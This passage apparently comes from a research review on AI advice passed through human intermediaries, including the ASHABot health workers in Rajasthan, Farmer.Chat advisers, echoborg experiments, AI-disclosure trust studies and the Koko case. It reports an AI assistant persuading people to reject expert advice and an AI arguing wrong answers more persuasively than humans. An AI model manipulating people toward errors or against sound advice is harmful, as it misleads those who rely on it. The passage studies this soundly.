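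In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested whether an AI assistant could turn people against human experts' advice on public spending. They told 407 people about a fictional city planning flood barriers, and about a panel of experts who recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, talked with an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again. Most of those who first approved the budget then rejected it, whether or not the assistant was warm in tone or tailored its explanations to their background.

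The result doesn't show that people prefer an AI's word to an expert's. The assistant spoke last and could answer questions, while the experts gave only a written statement and could not reply. No group heard the same counterarguments from a person, so a person might have changed just as many votes.

### Why people can distrust an AI and still be persuaded by it

Low trust in AI can coexist with high persuasion by AI, and the two findings come largely from different comparisons. Researchers who study labels hold the text constant, so any difference must come from the name attached to it. In a persuasion contest, the AI writes its own text and can include several times as much information as a human opponent. An AI can therefore be trusted less because of its name and still be more persuasive because of what it writes. Sun and colleagues observed both effects in the same people, who trusted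 text more when the AI had written it but less when it was labeled as AI-written.

The effect sizes also suggest that an AI could disclose that it is an AI and still move opinion further than a human debater. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, the AI label probably reduced persuasion by no more than about three points compared with the human label. In the work by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI moved opinion four to eight points further than human persuaders did. The comparison is rough because the studies used different topics and formats.

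The subject of the advice explains some of the remaining conflict in the findings. People penalize AI advice most clearly in medicine and religion, where they want someone to understand their circumstances or share their beliefs. The penalty is weakest for policy questions and puzzles, where people can judge an argument on its merits. Participants in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues did not rate the AI's messages as less accurate.

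Distrust does not reliably stop people from using chatbots or from following an AI's advice. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI had less trust in the assistant's competence but were more likely to change their decision after talking to it. People who trusted the assistant more were still more likely to follow it. But a deployer that used trust surveys to decide whether it needed a human spokesperson could easily misjudge how much influence its system already had.

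### What a person could still add

People might be more willing to act when a person is involved. Jackson and colleagues observed that worshippers gave more money to a human preacher than to a robot, whereas Reis and colleagues and *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* recorded only what people said they would do. The charity experiment points the other way, but its participants did not know when they were talking to an AI, while the temple visitors could see the robot. People may respond less generously to a machine when they recognise it as one. Researchers could test the effect of a person's backing on medical advice by having doctors vouch for an AI's recommendation to some patients and not others, then checking who took the tablets.

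A person can also answer questions. Havin and Kleinman found that conversation with either a human or a bot had no benefit over a written paragraph. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI that discussed its answer won agreement 42% of the time, compared with 17% for an AI that only stated it. The second AI gave no reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of asking questions, but it does show that an AI can provide much of what a conversation offers. A nurse's advantage would have to come from things the system lacks, such as knowing that her patient lives alone and has fallen before. This would also address the worry about uniqueness that Longoni and colleagues identified.

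However, a nurse or doctor who explains an AI's advice in her own words talks more slowly than the AI would, so she will make fewer claims and may persuade fewer people. Patients might be better off as a result, because listeners in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were bad at distinguishing true claims from false ones. But a deployer that only wants patients to accept the advice may do better by letting the AI talk to them directly.

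A patient might also accept advice more readily because she knows that a named doctor will answer for a mistake, but these experiments provide little evidence about this. Longoni and colleagues explained resistance to AI by the fear of neglect, and Jackson and colleagues by doubts about whether a program can think or feel. To test the effect of accountability, researchers would have to vary the doctor's responsibility while keeping the advice and the doctor's name the same.

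People may also be less effective than an AI at spreading errors. When the human advisers in the experiment by Jones and colleagues had to argue for a wrong answer on the final question, they succeeded 33% of the time, and only 26% of the time when they had originally chosen the right one. The AI succeeded with 63% of its wrong answers. The humans were following instructions to persuade, but they had to invent their own arguments for something they thought was false, and they did it badly. A person who relays the AI's arguments would not have that difficulty, so a wrong message could be argued as fluently as the AI would argue it and also benefit from that person's reputation.

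## What does a cultural translator add, and what can be lost?

A cultural translator can make an AI system useful to people who could not use it themselves, but those people then depend on her to know what it advised. *Intermediated technology use in developing communities* (Sambasivan, Cutrell and colleagues, 2010) describes a similar arrangement from before chatbots in two Bangalore slums, where people who could not read, operate a device or afford one used technology through someone with the skills. The helper entered what the other person wanted, interpreted what the device showed, or did both. When she did both, the other person had to trust her with the question as well as the answer, and the wording of a question can affect a language model's answer.

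### What the translator does

*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most detailed accounts of this work. The researchers gave 20 community health workers in Rajasthan, India, a chatbot on WhatsApp for three and a half months in 2024. These workers, called ASHAs, have three to four weeks of initial training and each serve about 1,000 people. The chatbot used the language model GPT-4 to compose answers in Hindi from government guidelines and training handbooks. Microsoft Research built it with Khushi Baby, a local charity.

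The health worker first chooses what to pass on. One health worker visited an anaemic pregnant woman who wanted to know what to eat. The bot suggested foods including lentils, rice, egg and fish, and the health worker passed the suggestions on straight away. If the family had been vegetarian, a good translator would have left out the egg and fish and asked the bot for substitutes.

The health worker then puts the advice into local terms. Staff at Khushi Baby who tested the bot found its Hindi "too pure", meaning too formal for everyday speech, so the researchers changed the translation software. Most of the health workers Ramjee and colleagues interviewed also spoke Mewari, a regional language, so they could explain the bot's answers in words it did not use.

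Listeners often object, and the translator has to reply. Two women in one village were afraid of Antara, a contraceptive injection, because they had heard that it disrupted periods and thought it would leave them permanently infertile. Their health worker, who knew what they were afraid of, asked the bot, which replied that irregular periods were a temporary side effect and that the injection did not cause infertility. She explained this to the women that evening and showed them the answer on her phone, and both came for the injection the next morning.

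The translator also passes questions and complaints back to the system and its makers, but some never reach them. One health worker did not ask the bot about domestic violence because she feared someone could trace the question to her. Another typed a question about menstruation and then deleted it because she believed the man who had introduced her to the bot would answer it. A developer who studied only the questions the bot received could wrongly conclude that villagers had little interest in either subject.

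### Whom the translator represents

The sociologists Gould and Fernandez (1989) classified brokers, people who pass something from one person to another, by which groups the sender, broker and receiver belong to. The LibreTexts textbook page *Brokerage* explains that a gatekeeper belongs to the receiver's group and a representative to the sender's. A liaison connects two groups and belongs to neither. The remaining types, the coordinator and the consultant, connect people within a single group. The table applies the scheme to someone who mediates between a village and the organisation that runs an AI system.

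| The translator belongs to | When she passes on the system's advice | When she takes villagers' questions to the system |
|---|---|---|
| The village | Gatekeeper | Representative of the village |
| The organisation | Representative of the organisation | Gatekeeper |
| Neither | Liaison | Liaison |

A health worker in Rajasthan fits more than one row. She works in her own community, but the Indian government pays her for particular tasks, and the bot's welcome messages presented it as a partnership with the state health ministry. When she tells a neighbour that a contraceptive is safe, she may be answering a friend's worry or promoting a government programme. She may not be sure which, and her neighbour has even less information to judge by.

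Belonging to the village has advantages. The William T. Grant Foundation argues that gatekeepers can filter information well because they share a setting with the people who receive it and can judge what is worth passing on. But a gatekeeper can hold back something her neighbours would have wanted to hear. An employee of the developer would be less likely to know what the villagers needed and have a reason to play down the system's mistakes. A hired interpreter from another town might favour neither side, but villagers would have little reason to tell a stranger about their periods or their marriages.

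### Who asked and who checked

The health workers in Rajasthan sent the bot 1,761 messages. They typed 251, spoke 470 and sent the other 1,040 (59%) by tapping follow-up questions that the bot had suggested. Some health workers found it hard to think of follow-up questions and learned from the suggestions, which included medical terms new to them. But because the bot wrote most of the messages, the record of questions reflects its suggestions more than what villagers wanted to know.

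Before the launch, two doctors rated samples of the bot's answers as 94% and 85% accurate. Once the study began, the bot sent most answers directly to the health workers, although the researchers and the charity's staff monitored the conversations. When the bot could not find an answer in its documents, it replied that it had not found one and forwarded the question to the health workers' supervisors, 15 nurse-midwives with 18 months of training. At least three of them had to agree before the bot sent an answer back.

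This system of checks rarely worked. The bot forwarded 264 questions, and the nurse-midwives agreed on answers to 19. Those answers took nearly 59 hours on average, by which time the health workers had usually found out some other way. The nurse-midwives were not paid for the extra work, and some thought the questions were too basic. Others ignored questions they could not answer because they did not want their ignorance on record.

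The health workers first tested the bot with questions whose answers they already knew, and sometimes compared its replies with their handbooks or asked a doctor. They checked less as they came to trust it. They said that if the bot and a supervisor disagreed, they would be more inclined to believe the bot, partly because of its link to the government. One explained that "whatever the government says is correct."

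Because health workers could ask the bot privately, supervisors were also more likely to miss mistakes. In a crowded vaccination session, one health worker gave two babies each other's vaccines. She asked the bot, which told her she could give the missed vaccines the following month, and she stopped worrying. She said she would otherwise have visited the babies' homes repeatedly to check on them. She avoided a scolding, but those visits might have caught a bad reaction.

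Ramjee and colleagues measured how the health workers used the bot and what they thought of it. When the bot asked whether an answer had helped, 95.7% of replies were positive. But the researchers interviewed only the more active users and did not measure whether villagers understood the advice or became healthier.

### Farm advisers in Kenya, India and Ghana

Farmer.Chat, a chatbot from the development organisation Digital Green, also reaches many people through intermediaries. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues (2024), nearly all from Digital Green, report in *Farmer.Chat* that it had 8,805 users in Kenya. These included government advisers, who may have to serve 1,000 to 5,000 farmers each, and "lead farmers", who each pass information to 15 to 30 others. The advisers told the researchers that farmers often asked about subjects outside the advisers' expertise. The chatbot can help with such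 questions, but advisers are also least able to notice when its answers to them are wrong.

The chatbot translated questions from Swahili and other languages into English, composed its answer in English, and translated that back. A lead farmer who then explained the answer in a local language added a third translation. Digital Green's staff studied logs of the chatbot conversations to improve the system, but the logs did not include what the lead farmer told his neighbours.

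Digital Green's *Women Who Grow* describes women in Odisha, in eastern India, called community resource persons, who use the chatbot Farmer.Chat to answer questions from a farming collective. The farmers it quotes are pleased that they no longer have to wait for an expert who visits twice a month. The benefit is believable, but the account comes from the chatbot's developer and does not compare the women's answers with the chatbot's.

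60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) gives some idea of how far people depart from Farmer.Chat's advice even when they use it without an intermediary. Interviewers telephoned 450 Kenyan farmers picked at random from Digital Green's user records, reminded each of a recent question and asked what they had done as a result. The interviewers did not know what the chatbot had replied. Analysts later compared the farmers' accounts with the logged replies.

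Of the 282 farmers whose actions the analysts could compare with the chatbot's advice, 39% had followed it, 41% had partly followed it, and 20% had done something else. In one case the chatbot suggested a unit for rearing black soldier flies, and the farmer bought pesticide. Some farmers may have had good reasons to depart from the advice, such as its cost, and others may have misremembered what they did. But 82% of users called the chatbot's recommendations very trustworthy, so distrust is unlikely to be the main explanation.

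These farmers were also intermediaries. In the previous 30 days, 79% of them had shared the chatbot's advice with other people, and about a third of those who shared it had told more than ten people. 60 Decibels did not ask the people they told what they had heard. If farmers described what they had done on their own land and called it the chatbot's advice, many of those people heard something the chatbot had not recommended.

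*Pezego-HITL* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement for advice on pests and crop diseases in Ghana. A government farm adviser in the same area must verify each of the system's recommendations before the farmer receives it, which gives the adviser a chance to stop bad advice. But the system is meant to relieve a severe shortage of farm advisers, and it needs their time for every recommendation. The nurse-midwives in Rajasthan had to deal only with the questions the bot could not answer, and they still ignored most of those questions.

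Better evidence on whether such chatbots help farmers may come from a randomised trial in Kenya, due to run from September 2025 to March 2027. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, lists farmers' knowledge, adoption of new methods, productivity and income among the outcomes to be measured. According to the entry, updated in April 2026, the researchers will also test wider training within villages and feedback sessions with Digital Green. These treatments could show whether Farmer.Chat works and whether training helps, but they are not designed to compare farmers who read the chatbot's advice with farmers who hear it from an adviser.

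### How meaning gets lost

A translator can do harm with a small, well-meant change. Suppose a baby has a mild fever after a vaccination, and her mother asks a health worker whether it is dangerous. The AI system answers, "This is probably safe, but see a doctor if it worsens." The health worker thinks "probably" will make her sound incompetent, and she doesn't want to frighten the mother into an unnecessary trip to the nearest doctor, who is two hours away. So she tells the mother, "It is safe," and leaves out the advice to see a doctor if the fever worsens.

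If the health worker gives only the short answer, the mother doesn't learn that it was uncertain, or what to do if the fever gets worse. Suppose 100 mothers ask the same question and five of the babies get worse. With the full answer, those five mothers know they should see a doctor. With the short one, they have been told by someone they trust that nothing is wrong, and they may wait longer than if they had asked nobody. The other 95 babies recover either way, and their mothers may well prefer the more confident answer. The short answer could therefore score higher in a satisfaction survey even though it is more dangerous, and most of the cases the health worker sees would suggest that she had been right to give it.

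The health worker also changed her role when she turned the system's "probably safe" into "It is safe." She is now guaranteeing a judgement of her own without having checked anything. She could have given a short answer that was still faithful to the system's: "Most babies get over this, but if she gets worse, take her to the doctor." If the mother then asked what "worse" would look like, the health worker could ask the system and bring back a more useful warning than the original.

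Translators also add their own beliefs. The most active health worker in Rajasthan thought that women should take iron tablets at night after food, but the bot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her supervisor, who agreed with her, and kept her view, although Ramjee and colleagues judged the bot correct. The supervisor was there to protect villagers from the bot's mistakes, but here she reinforced a local belief that the bot had tried to correct. The health worker also rejected the bot's statement that her duties included helping victims of violence get medical and legal help. A woman in her village who needed that help might never learn that she could ask for it.

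A translator can also read more into an answer than it contains. Another health worker preferred the bot's advice on low haemoglobin to her supervisor's because the bot explained which foods to eat, while the supervisor just told her to give the medicine. She concluded that a patient "might not even need to take medicines." The answer she described does not support that conclusion, and acting on it could harm a pregnant woman with severe anaemia. The study does not report whether the health worker told any patient this.

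The arrangement can depend on very few people. One of the 20 health workers sent 555 messages, nearly a third of the total, while two sent none. One nurse-midwife sent nearly a third of the supervisors' replies. If the most active health worker had left, her village would have lost most of its access to the bot. What her neighbours heard about iron tablets and violence also depended on her own views.

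Colonial rule created a more extreme form of this dependence wherever officials did not speak the local language. An official learned what villagers wanted only through his interpreter, and the villagers learned his decisions from the same man. This gave the interpreter power over both sides. He could soften a complaint, exaggerate an order or demand a favour before passing on either, and neither side could catch him without a second interpreter.

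A health worker with a chatbot has less power than the interpreter had, because she can show people the screen, as the health worker who explained Antara did. The bot could also read its answers aloud, which would help people who can't read but understand Hindi. But someone who speaks only Mewari depends on the health worker almost as completely as the villagers depended on the interpreter. The developer also depends on her, because it sees the question she typed but not the one her neighbour asked. If a second health worker occasionally visited and asked villagers what they had heard, both the villagers and the developer could check what the first had passed on.

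### Whether listeners can tell a faithful rendering from a fluent one

People find it hard to judge whether a translation is faithful, even with the original in front of them. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people English texts that a program had supposedly translated into Chinese and back, though the researchers had prepared the results in advance. One version of each text was easy to read but left out a good deal, and the other restored much of what was missing. Participants saw the original beside the result and rated the translation's quality from 1 to 7.

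Participants preferred the more faithful version of simple stories, rating it 5.85 on average against 5.27 for the easier one. For passages from the *Meditations* of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, they rated the two almost equally, at 5.23 and 5.21, even though the versions were very different. The faithful version overlapped with the original by 45% on the researchers' measure of shared vocabulary, and the easier one by only 14%.

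The experiment had weaknesses. The researchers collected ratings of the two versions at different times, so they did not assign people to them at random. Participants also gave a single score for overall quality, and some may have noticed the missing content but valued easy reading more. Even so, unlike a villager, they could read the original in their own language and take their time over it. The mother who hears "It is safe" has nothing to compare it with, and the sentence sounds natural.

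The evidence that translators increase acceptance is stronger than the evidence that they improve understanding. The two women in Rajasthan accepted the injection, but nobody reported asking them afterwards what they knew about it. Fertility can take several months to return after the last injection, and the health worker's account of the answer did not mention this. A woman who hoped to have a baby the following year could have believed the answer, accepted the injection and later regretted it. The Oakland experiment, in which Black men accepted more tests from Black doctors, also measured what patients agreed to and not what they understood.

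A good translator would probably help people understand. In the survey by 60 Decibels, 36% of users did not find all of the chatbot's information easy to understand. Most often they said the language was too difficult, and others said the chatbot explained terms badly or gave unclear examples. An adviser who knows the farmer and the land could fix all these problems. The need is probably greater among people the survey missed, since half of those interviewed had been to a university or polytechnic.

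Researchers could measure the effect by adapting the survey's method. They would randomly assign some farmers to use the chatbot themselves and others to hear its answers from an adviser. A few days later, interviewers who had not seen the answers would ask each farmer what the advice was, how certain it was and what should prompt them to seek more help. Comparing the farmers' accounts with the logged answers would show what the adviser had made clearer and what had been lost.

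## What happens when listeners do not know that the words are a machine's?

People usually assume that a speaker's words are their own. In experiments, few listeners suspected a computer even when the words made little sense, so an intermediary could probably hide an AI system's part in a message easily. People tend to trust a speaker less once the speaker admits that AI was involved. They seem to trust the speaker even less when somebody else reveals it, although there is less evidence for this.

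### Milgram's cyranoids

In the late 1970s the psychologist Stanley Milgram trained assistants to repeat whatever an unseen person told them to say. He called the combination of speaker and hidden source a cyranoid, after *Cyrano de Bergerac*, a play in which a poet gives a handsome but inarticulate nobleman the words to woo a woman. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *Offscreen and in the chair next to you*, explain that the technique is easy to learn. The speaker hears the source through an earpiece and can repeat the words a few hundred milliseconds later. Because he doesn't have to think of what to say, he can concentrate on matching his gestures to the words.

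Milgram supplied the words that 11- and 12-year-old children spoke in interviews with teachers, and the teachers did not notice. He called this failure the "cyranic illusion". He died in 1984 without formally publishing the work. *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication* (Corti, 2015) traced its history through Milgram's papers at Yale.

Corti and Gillespie repeated two of Milgram's pilot studies. In one, participants talked for ten minutes with a man who either spoke for himself or repeated the words of a woman in another room. None of the participants thought anyone was feeding him lines. In the other, panels of three to five people interviewed a stranger for 20 minutes to judge his intellectual ability. A 12-year-old boy and a university professor took turns speaking each other's words, and the great majority of interviewers believed they were hearing the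 speaker's own answers.

Corti also found that people adjusted what they said to suit the person they could see. So when a nurse relays a machine's advice, a patient who believes the advice is the nurse's own will ask the questions she would ask a nurse. She has no reason to ask how often the machine makes up facts, or whether it was given her medical record. In Goffman's terms, she takes the nurse, who is only the animator, for the author and principal too.

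### A chatbot's words in a human mouth

In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) replaced the hidden person with a chatbot, which made the speaker an echoborg. They ran three experiments, mostly with Cleverbot, a program that built its replies from past online conversations with people.

In one experiment, 41 interrogators in a Turing test typed messages to a human and a chatbot for ten minutes and tried to tell which was which. Some read the replies on a screen, while others heard two women speak them aloud. All 21 who read the replies picked out the human, as did 18 of the 20 who heard them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But those who read the chatbot's words gave it an average of 2.14 out of 10 for how human it seemed, while those who heard a woman speak them gave it 4.05.

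The researchers had told the interrogators that the two women would only repeat what they received, and the interrogators knew that one of the sources was a chatbot. Disclosure helped them identify the chatbot, but the chatbot still seemed more human when a person spoke for it. A program may likewise seem more human to patients when a nurse reads out its advice, even if she tells them that the advice comes from a program.

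In a different experiment, Corti and Gillespie told 58 people that they would talk either with someone passing on a chatbot's words or with someone only pretending to be a chatbot. The words always came from a chatbot. Of the 30 people who read the replies, 11 thought that a person was pretending, compared with 22 of the 28 who sat opposite an echoborg. Participants who were unsure where the words came from tended to attribute them to the person they could see.

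The last experiment was closest to ordinary life, because its 41 participants expected to chat with another volunteer and heard nothing about chatbots beforehand. As they spoke, a researcher next door typed their words into one of three chatbots, Cleverbot, Mitsuku or Rose. In interviews afterwards, 14 of the 21 participants who had read the chatbot's replies said they had felt they were talking to a computer, compared with 3 of the 20 who had heard the replies from a woman sitting across from them.

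The listeners noticed that something was wrong. Corti and Gillespie describe an exchange in which a puzzled participant asks "Sorry?" and hears "I forgive you." Fifteen of the 20 people who met the echoborg suspected that she was acting or giving scripted answers. The listeners rated her no more human-like than the readers rated the text (2.70 out of 10, against 2.95). But they attributed the program's faults to the woman. Their most common words for her were "awkward", "shy" and "introverted", and three people said "autistic", while the readers' most common word was "computer".

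They were also less comfortable, at 3.44 out of 10 compared with 5.52 for the readers. Corti and Gillespie suggest that people expect more understanding from someone in the same room and so notice more when it is missing. The gap was clear for Mitsuku and Rose but not for Cleverbot, although this comparison is weak because each group had only six or seven people.

Listeners may also work harder to make sense of a machine's words when a human speaks them. Corti reports another study in which people were more likely to try to clear up a misunderstanding when they believed they were talking to a human. In a clinic, this could help a patient if it leads her to ask the nurse to explain an odd instruction. But a nurse who is only repeating a program's words may not know the answer.

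### What fluent language models would probably change

The echoborg experiments had only 20 people in a group, so a result of 3 in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%. All the speakers were female graduate students. The participants knew they were in a psychology laboratory, which may be why so many suspected an act. Replies took about four to six seconds on average, because a researcher had to type each remark and then read the answer into a microphone.

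The chatbots were also poor by present standards. They changed the subject, forgot what they had said and could not repair misunderstandings. Current language models make far fewer of these mistakes, so listeners would probably feel more comfortable with an echoborg who spoke a current model's words, and have less reason to suspect a script. This is an inference from the older results, and it could be wrong if, for instance, the model's answers sounded too polished for casual talk.

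As a program's writing approaches a person's, a human speaker should add less to how human it seems. The Turing test gives this inference some support. When a real person wrote the replies, interrogators rated them about equally human whether they read them (8.76) or heard someone else speak them (8.15). A human speaker made a difference only when the words were bad.

The speaker could still hide where the words came from. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, nearly everyone who chatted with GPT-5 by text recognised it as an AI. Readers can notice the speed, length and layout of a machine's answers, but a nurse removes all these clues if she reads the answer beforehand and gives the gist in her own voice. She needs no earpiece, and her patient hears no delay. This deception would therefore be the hardest to detect, and much simpler than anything in Corti and Gillespie's laboratory.

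### What speakers lose by admitting to AI

The largest body of evidence on how disclosing AI use affects trust comes from Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study management and marketing at the University of Arizona. The university's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes their 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which people who admitted to using AI consistently lost trust. Softening the wording of the admission did not prevent the loss. Trust fell further when a third party exposed someone who had not disclosed their AI use.

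Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, propose an explanation for why disclosing AI use can lower trust. If a personnel manager reveals that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates, her colleagues may first see this as an unusual way to do the work, then conclude that she is less committed to it and that her decision is less authentically her own. In a vignette experiment, in which participants judged a short written scenario, disclosure lowered ratings of typicality, commitment and authenticity in turn, and trust fell as a result. A supplementary experiment found the same pattern.

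If the penalty comes partly from unfamiliarity, it should shrink as AI becomes an ordinary tool. Schilke and Reimann say in an article for the University of Arizona that it is unclear whether this will happen. People might still doubt a colleague's commitment after AI becomes familiar, because using it may still seem like taking a shortcut.

These findings may overstate the harm to an official intermediary. A manager who uses ChatGPT has handed over work that people expected her to do herself. But if a hospital openly gives a nurse the job of explaining its AI system's advice, she is doing what her patients expect, and they can still see her effort in the explanation. The findings apply more directly to a doctor whose patients came for her own opinion and learn that she got it from a program.

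The kind of message also matters. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, asked participants to imagine working on a neighbourhood event with a friend called John, who then sends them a message. Some messages carried a label saying AI had helped write parts of them. In the first of two studies, 119 people rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write what John wrote. The researchers divided the warm person's rating by the sum of the two ratings. A score of 0.5 means the message gave no indication of whether John was warm or cold. Ratings of 9 for the warm person and 3 for the cold person would give a score of 0.75.

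An apology scored 0.75 on average without the label and 0.50 with it. The labelled apology no longer counted as evidence that John was warm, but it did not make him seem cold. The score for a message blaming the participant rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, although that change was small enough to be due to chance.

The other study asked 280 people to rate John himself on seven-point scales.

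| John's message | Warmth without a label | Warmth with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The AI label lowered John's warmth rating only when his message was kind. His competence rating also fell, from 4.70 to 4.09 across all the messages, so disclosure damaged both parts of his credibility. When asked why he had used AI, most participants said he had needed help finding the words, or mentioned a sensitive topic or lack of time. Very few thought he didn't care.

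ChatGPT had written every message, including those without a label, so participants who saw no label gave John full credit for kind words a machine had written. A nurse who hides a program's part in a sympathetic letter could get the same credit as long as nobody finds out. But the experiment measured first impressions of an imagined friend, and one labelled letter may not change what patients think of a nurse they have known for years.

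Gallegos and colleagues found that labeling a policy argument as AI-generated does little to weaken it, so disclosure mainly reduces trust in the speaker. A hospital could decide that disclosure does little harm because patients still follow the advice, even as those patients gradually lose the trust in nurses that led the hospital to choose them as spokespeople.

### The Koko trial

The best-known case of hidden or half-hidden AI in a conversation that people expected to be human occurred at Koko, an online service where people ask strangers for emotional support. On 6 January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, to provide support to about 4,000 people. According to Gizmodo, GPT-3 drafted replies, which the volunteer helpers could edit, send or reject.

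New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* quotes Morris's posts about Koko's use of the system on about 30,000 messages. Recipients rated messages drafted by AI and supervised by humans significantly higher than messages written by humans alone, and response times fell by half, to well under a minute. Koko nevertheless withdrew the feature. Morris said that "simulated empathy feels weird, empty" and that the messages no longer worked once people learned that a machine had helped write them.

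According to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023), recipients saw a notice saying that someone had replied "in collaboration with Koko Bot". If so, the people who gave the high ratings had a disclosure in front of them, even if they overlooked it or did not know what Koko Bot was. The story is therefore a less clear example than it seems of good ratings during concealment and disappointment after discovery.

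Morris later said that Koko had not paired people with GPT-3 without their knowledge. IFLScience reports that people questioned how his statement that "everyone knew about the feature" could be consistent with his earlier account. He may have meant the helpers, who knew what they were sending. He also said that he had no official data to share, so outsiders cannot compare ratings from before and after recipients understood the notice, or check how many recipients minded.

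Koko is therefore weak evidence that discovery destroys trust, although Morris's explanation is plausible. Someone in distress may value a reply partly because a stranger took the trouble to write it. The same words would mean less if the stranger had only pressed a button, just as John's apology counted for less once it had a label. This should matter less for practical information, because someone asking when a clinic opens isn't looking for a sign that anybody cares.

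### Meat proxies

By 2026 people were also complaining about colleagues and friends who were open about using AI. On 3 August the programmer Niklas Gruhn objected to people who answer a question at work, or an argument in a group chat, by pasting in a long reply from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He wrote that it would be quicker to ask Claude himself: "I don't need a meat proxy in between." In *Don't be a meat proxy for an LLM*, Carrigan quotes the post at length and admits that he sometimes does something similar on his own blog. Willison (2026) credits Gruhn with the term but notes that Frank Allenby had used it in a similar way in March.

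A meat proxy is someone who passes on a chatbot's answers and adds nothing. Gruhn complained that the pasted answers were wordy, full of jargon and often wrong in ways that were hard to spot, which left the reader to do the checking. Rupert (2026) pointed out that the reader also doesn't know what the sender asked. If someone asks a chatbot which of two programming tools is better, it may recommend the more popular one because nobody mentioned that the company's teams use different software. Rupert said he would at least like to see the question, so he could judge how well the sender had understood the problem.

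*Meat-based LLM proxies* describes a more personal version, in which an upset person turns to a friend, who gives the story to a chatbot and pastes back its reassurance. The post argues that the chatbot will side with whoever is asking and that the friends lose their connection. A friend who is truthful about where the words came from may still let the other person down.

Gruhn's remedy was to read the AI's answer, check it and then write a response in one's own words, which he called "a decent certificate" of having done the earlier steps. But this evidence is easy to fake, because a chatbot can also rewrite its answer in a casual style, and the reader may never learn that AI was involved. The remedy works only if the sender has actually checked the answer, which makes him its guarantor.

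These are blog posts, mostly by people who work with software and can consult a chatbot whenever they like. The villagers whom health workers served in Rajasthan might feel differently, since some of them could not have used the chatbot themselves, and a relay is more useful to people who have trouble reaching the system directly.

### Whether to tell the audience

An intermediary who discloses that her words are a machine's may lose some of the trust the deployer chose her for, but she risks losing more if she conceals it and somebody finds out. The evidence that disclosure reduces trust is fairly strong. It includes Schilke and Reimann's long series of experiments, the work on apologies by Khadpe and colleagues, and the lower ratings people gave doctors who used AI. The main weakness is that these studies mostly asked people to judge strangers or characters in a story. Disclosure could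 also reduce trust less, or even increase it, where people think highly of AI, as the health workers in Rajasthan did of their chatbot.

There is less evidence that discovery reduces trust more than disclosure does. Schilke and Reimann's result on exposure by a third party is the most direct support. In a survey by the communications agency Mission North, reported in the public relations trade publication O'Dwyer's, 73% of respondents said undisclosed AI messages from executives would reduce their trust. But people often misjudge how they would react, and it is easy to disapprove of concealment in a survey. The Koko case also supports the claim, but it is an anecdote without data.

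Not disclosing AI use may also do harm even when nobody discovers it. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged writers of profile greetings to be less warm when they merely suspected the writers of using AI. As more people come to expect AI behind polished writing, they could suspect an honest nurse who writes well as much as a dishonest one.

Even if being found out damages trust more than disclosure does, an intermediary who cares only about her reputation may still decide to keep quiet. Suppose that admitting to using AI would lower a nurse's patients' trust in her by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that exposure would lower it by 30. Concealing one message would lose her less trust, on average, if the chance of exposure were below one in three. But nurses advise patients every day. If each concealed message carried a 3% chance of exposure, the chance that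 at least one would be exposed would pass one in three by the fourteenth message. Patients might then also doubt all her earlier advice.

Patients would probably not catch the nurse themselves. If few people noticed that a human speaker was relaying the words of a clumsy 2015 chatbot, patients are unlikely to notice that she is relaying those of a good language model. A colleague, a leaked document or two patients who compared suspiciously similar letters would be more likely to expose her.

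The calculation also leaves out the patient. If the patient never discovers the truth, the nurse's reputation survives, but the patient has still followed advice because she believed a trained person had thought about her case. Schilke and Reimann also point out that a penalty for disclosure falls on those who follow the rules and encourages everyone else to hide what they do. A hospital that asked its staff to be open and then judged them by their patients' satisfaction would give them a reason to keep quiet.

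What an intermediary discloses may matter as much as whether she discloses anything. For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan. The teachers disagreed about whether to tell students that AI had helped with their feedback. One said he would always tell them because they already recognised AI-generated text. Another feared that students would dismiss the whole comment as AI-generated. A third was willing to disclose AI's part in formal assessment but not in personal notes meant to show that he cared.

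The student cared most about whether the teacher had used their own judgement. AI wording was acceptable if it reflected the teacher's reading of the work, but feedback pasted in unread was not. The student also said that discovering undisclosed use would be a reason to seek help from someone else. One student's answer may not be representative, but it fits both Gruhn's complaint and Schilke and Reimann's finding about commitment, since in each case people wanted evidence that a person had done some work.

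Farooq and colleagues conclude that a bare AI label hides the teacher's review, whereas a statement of what the teacher checked and changed makes it visible. A nurse might similarly say, "The computer suggested halving your dose. I checked it against your chart and your last three readings, and I agree." She is then vouching for the suggestion. Farooq and colleagues recommend testing experimentally whether this kind of disclosure changes trust. Even if it does, the patient cannot see whether the nurse really looked at the chart, and she could say the same thing just as easily if she hadn't.

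## How can the public be manipulated through a trusted person?

A trusted person's endorsement is good evidence for a claim only if they would probably have refused to endorse the claim if it were false. Someone who can choose which experts the public hears from, pay them or change their minds can get endorsements for false claims almost as easily as for true ones. Listeners who don't know about this influence will give the endorsement more weight than it deserves. There is good evidence that AI companies and groups tied to the industry paid for endorsements in 2026, but much less that AI systems have gained spokespeople by winning people over themselves.

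### What an endorsement proves

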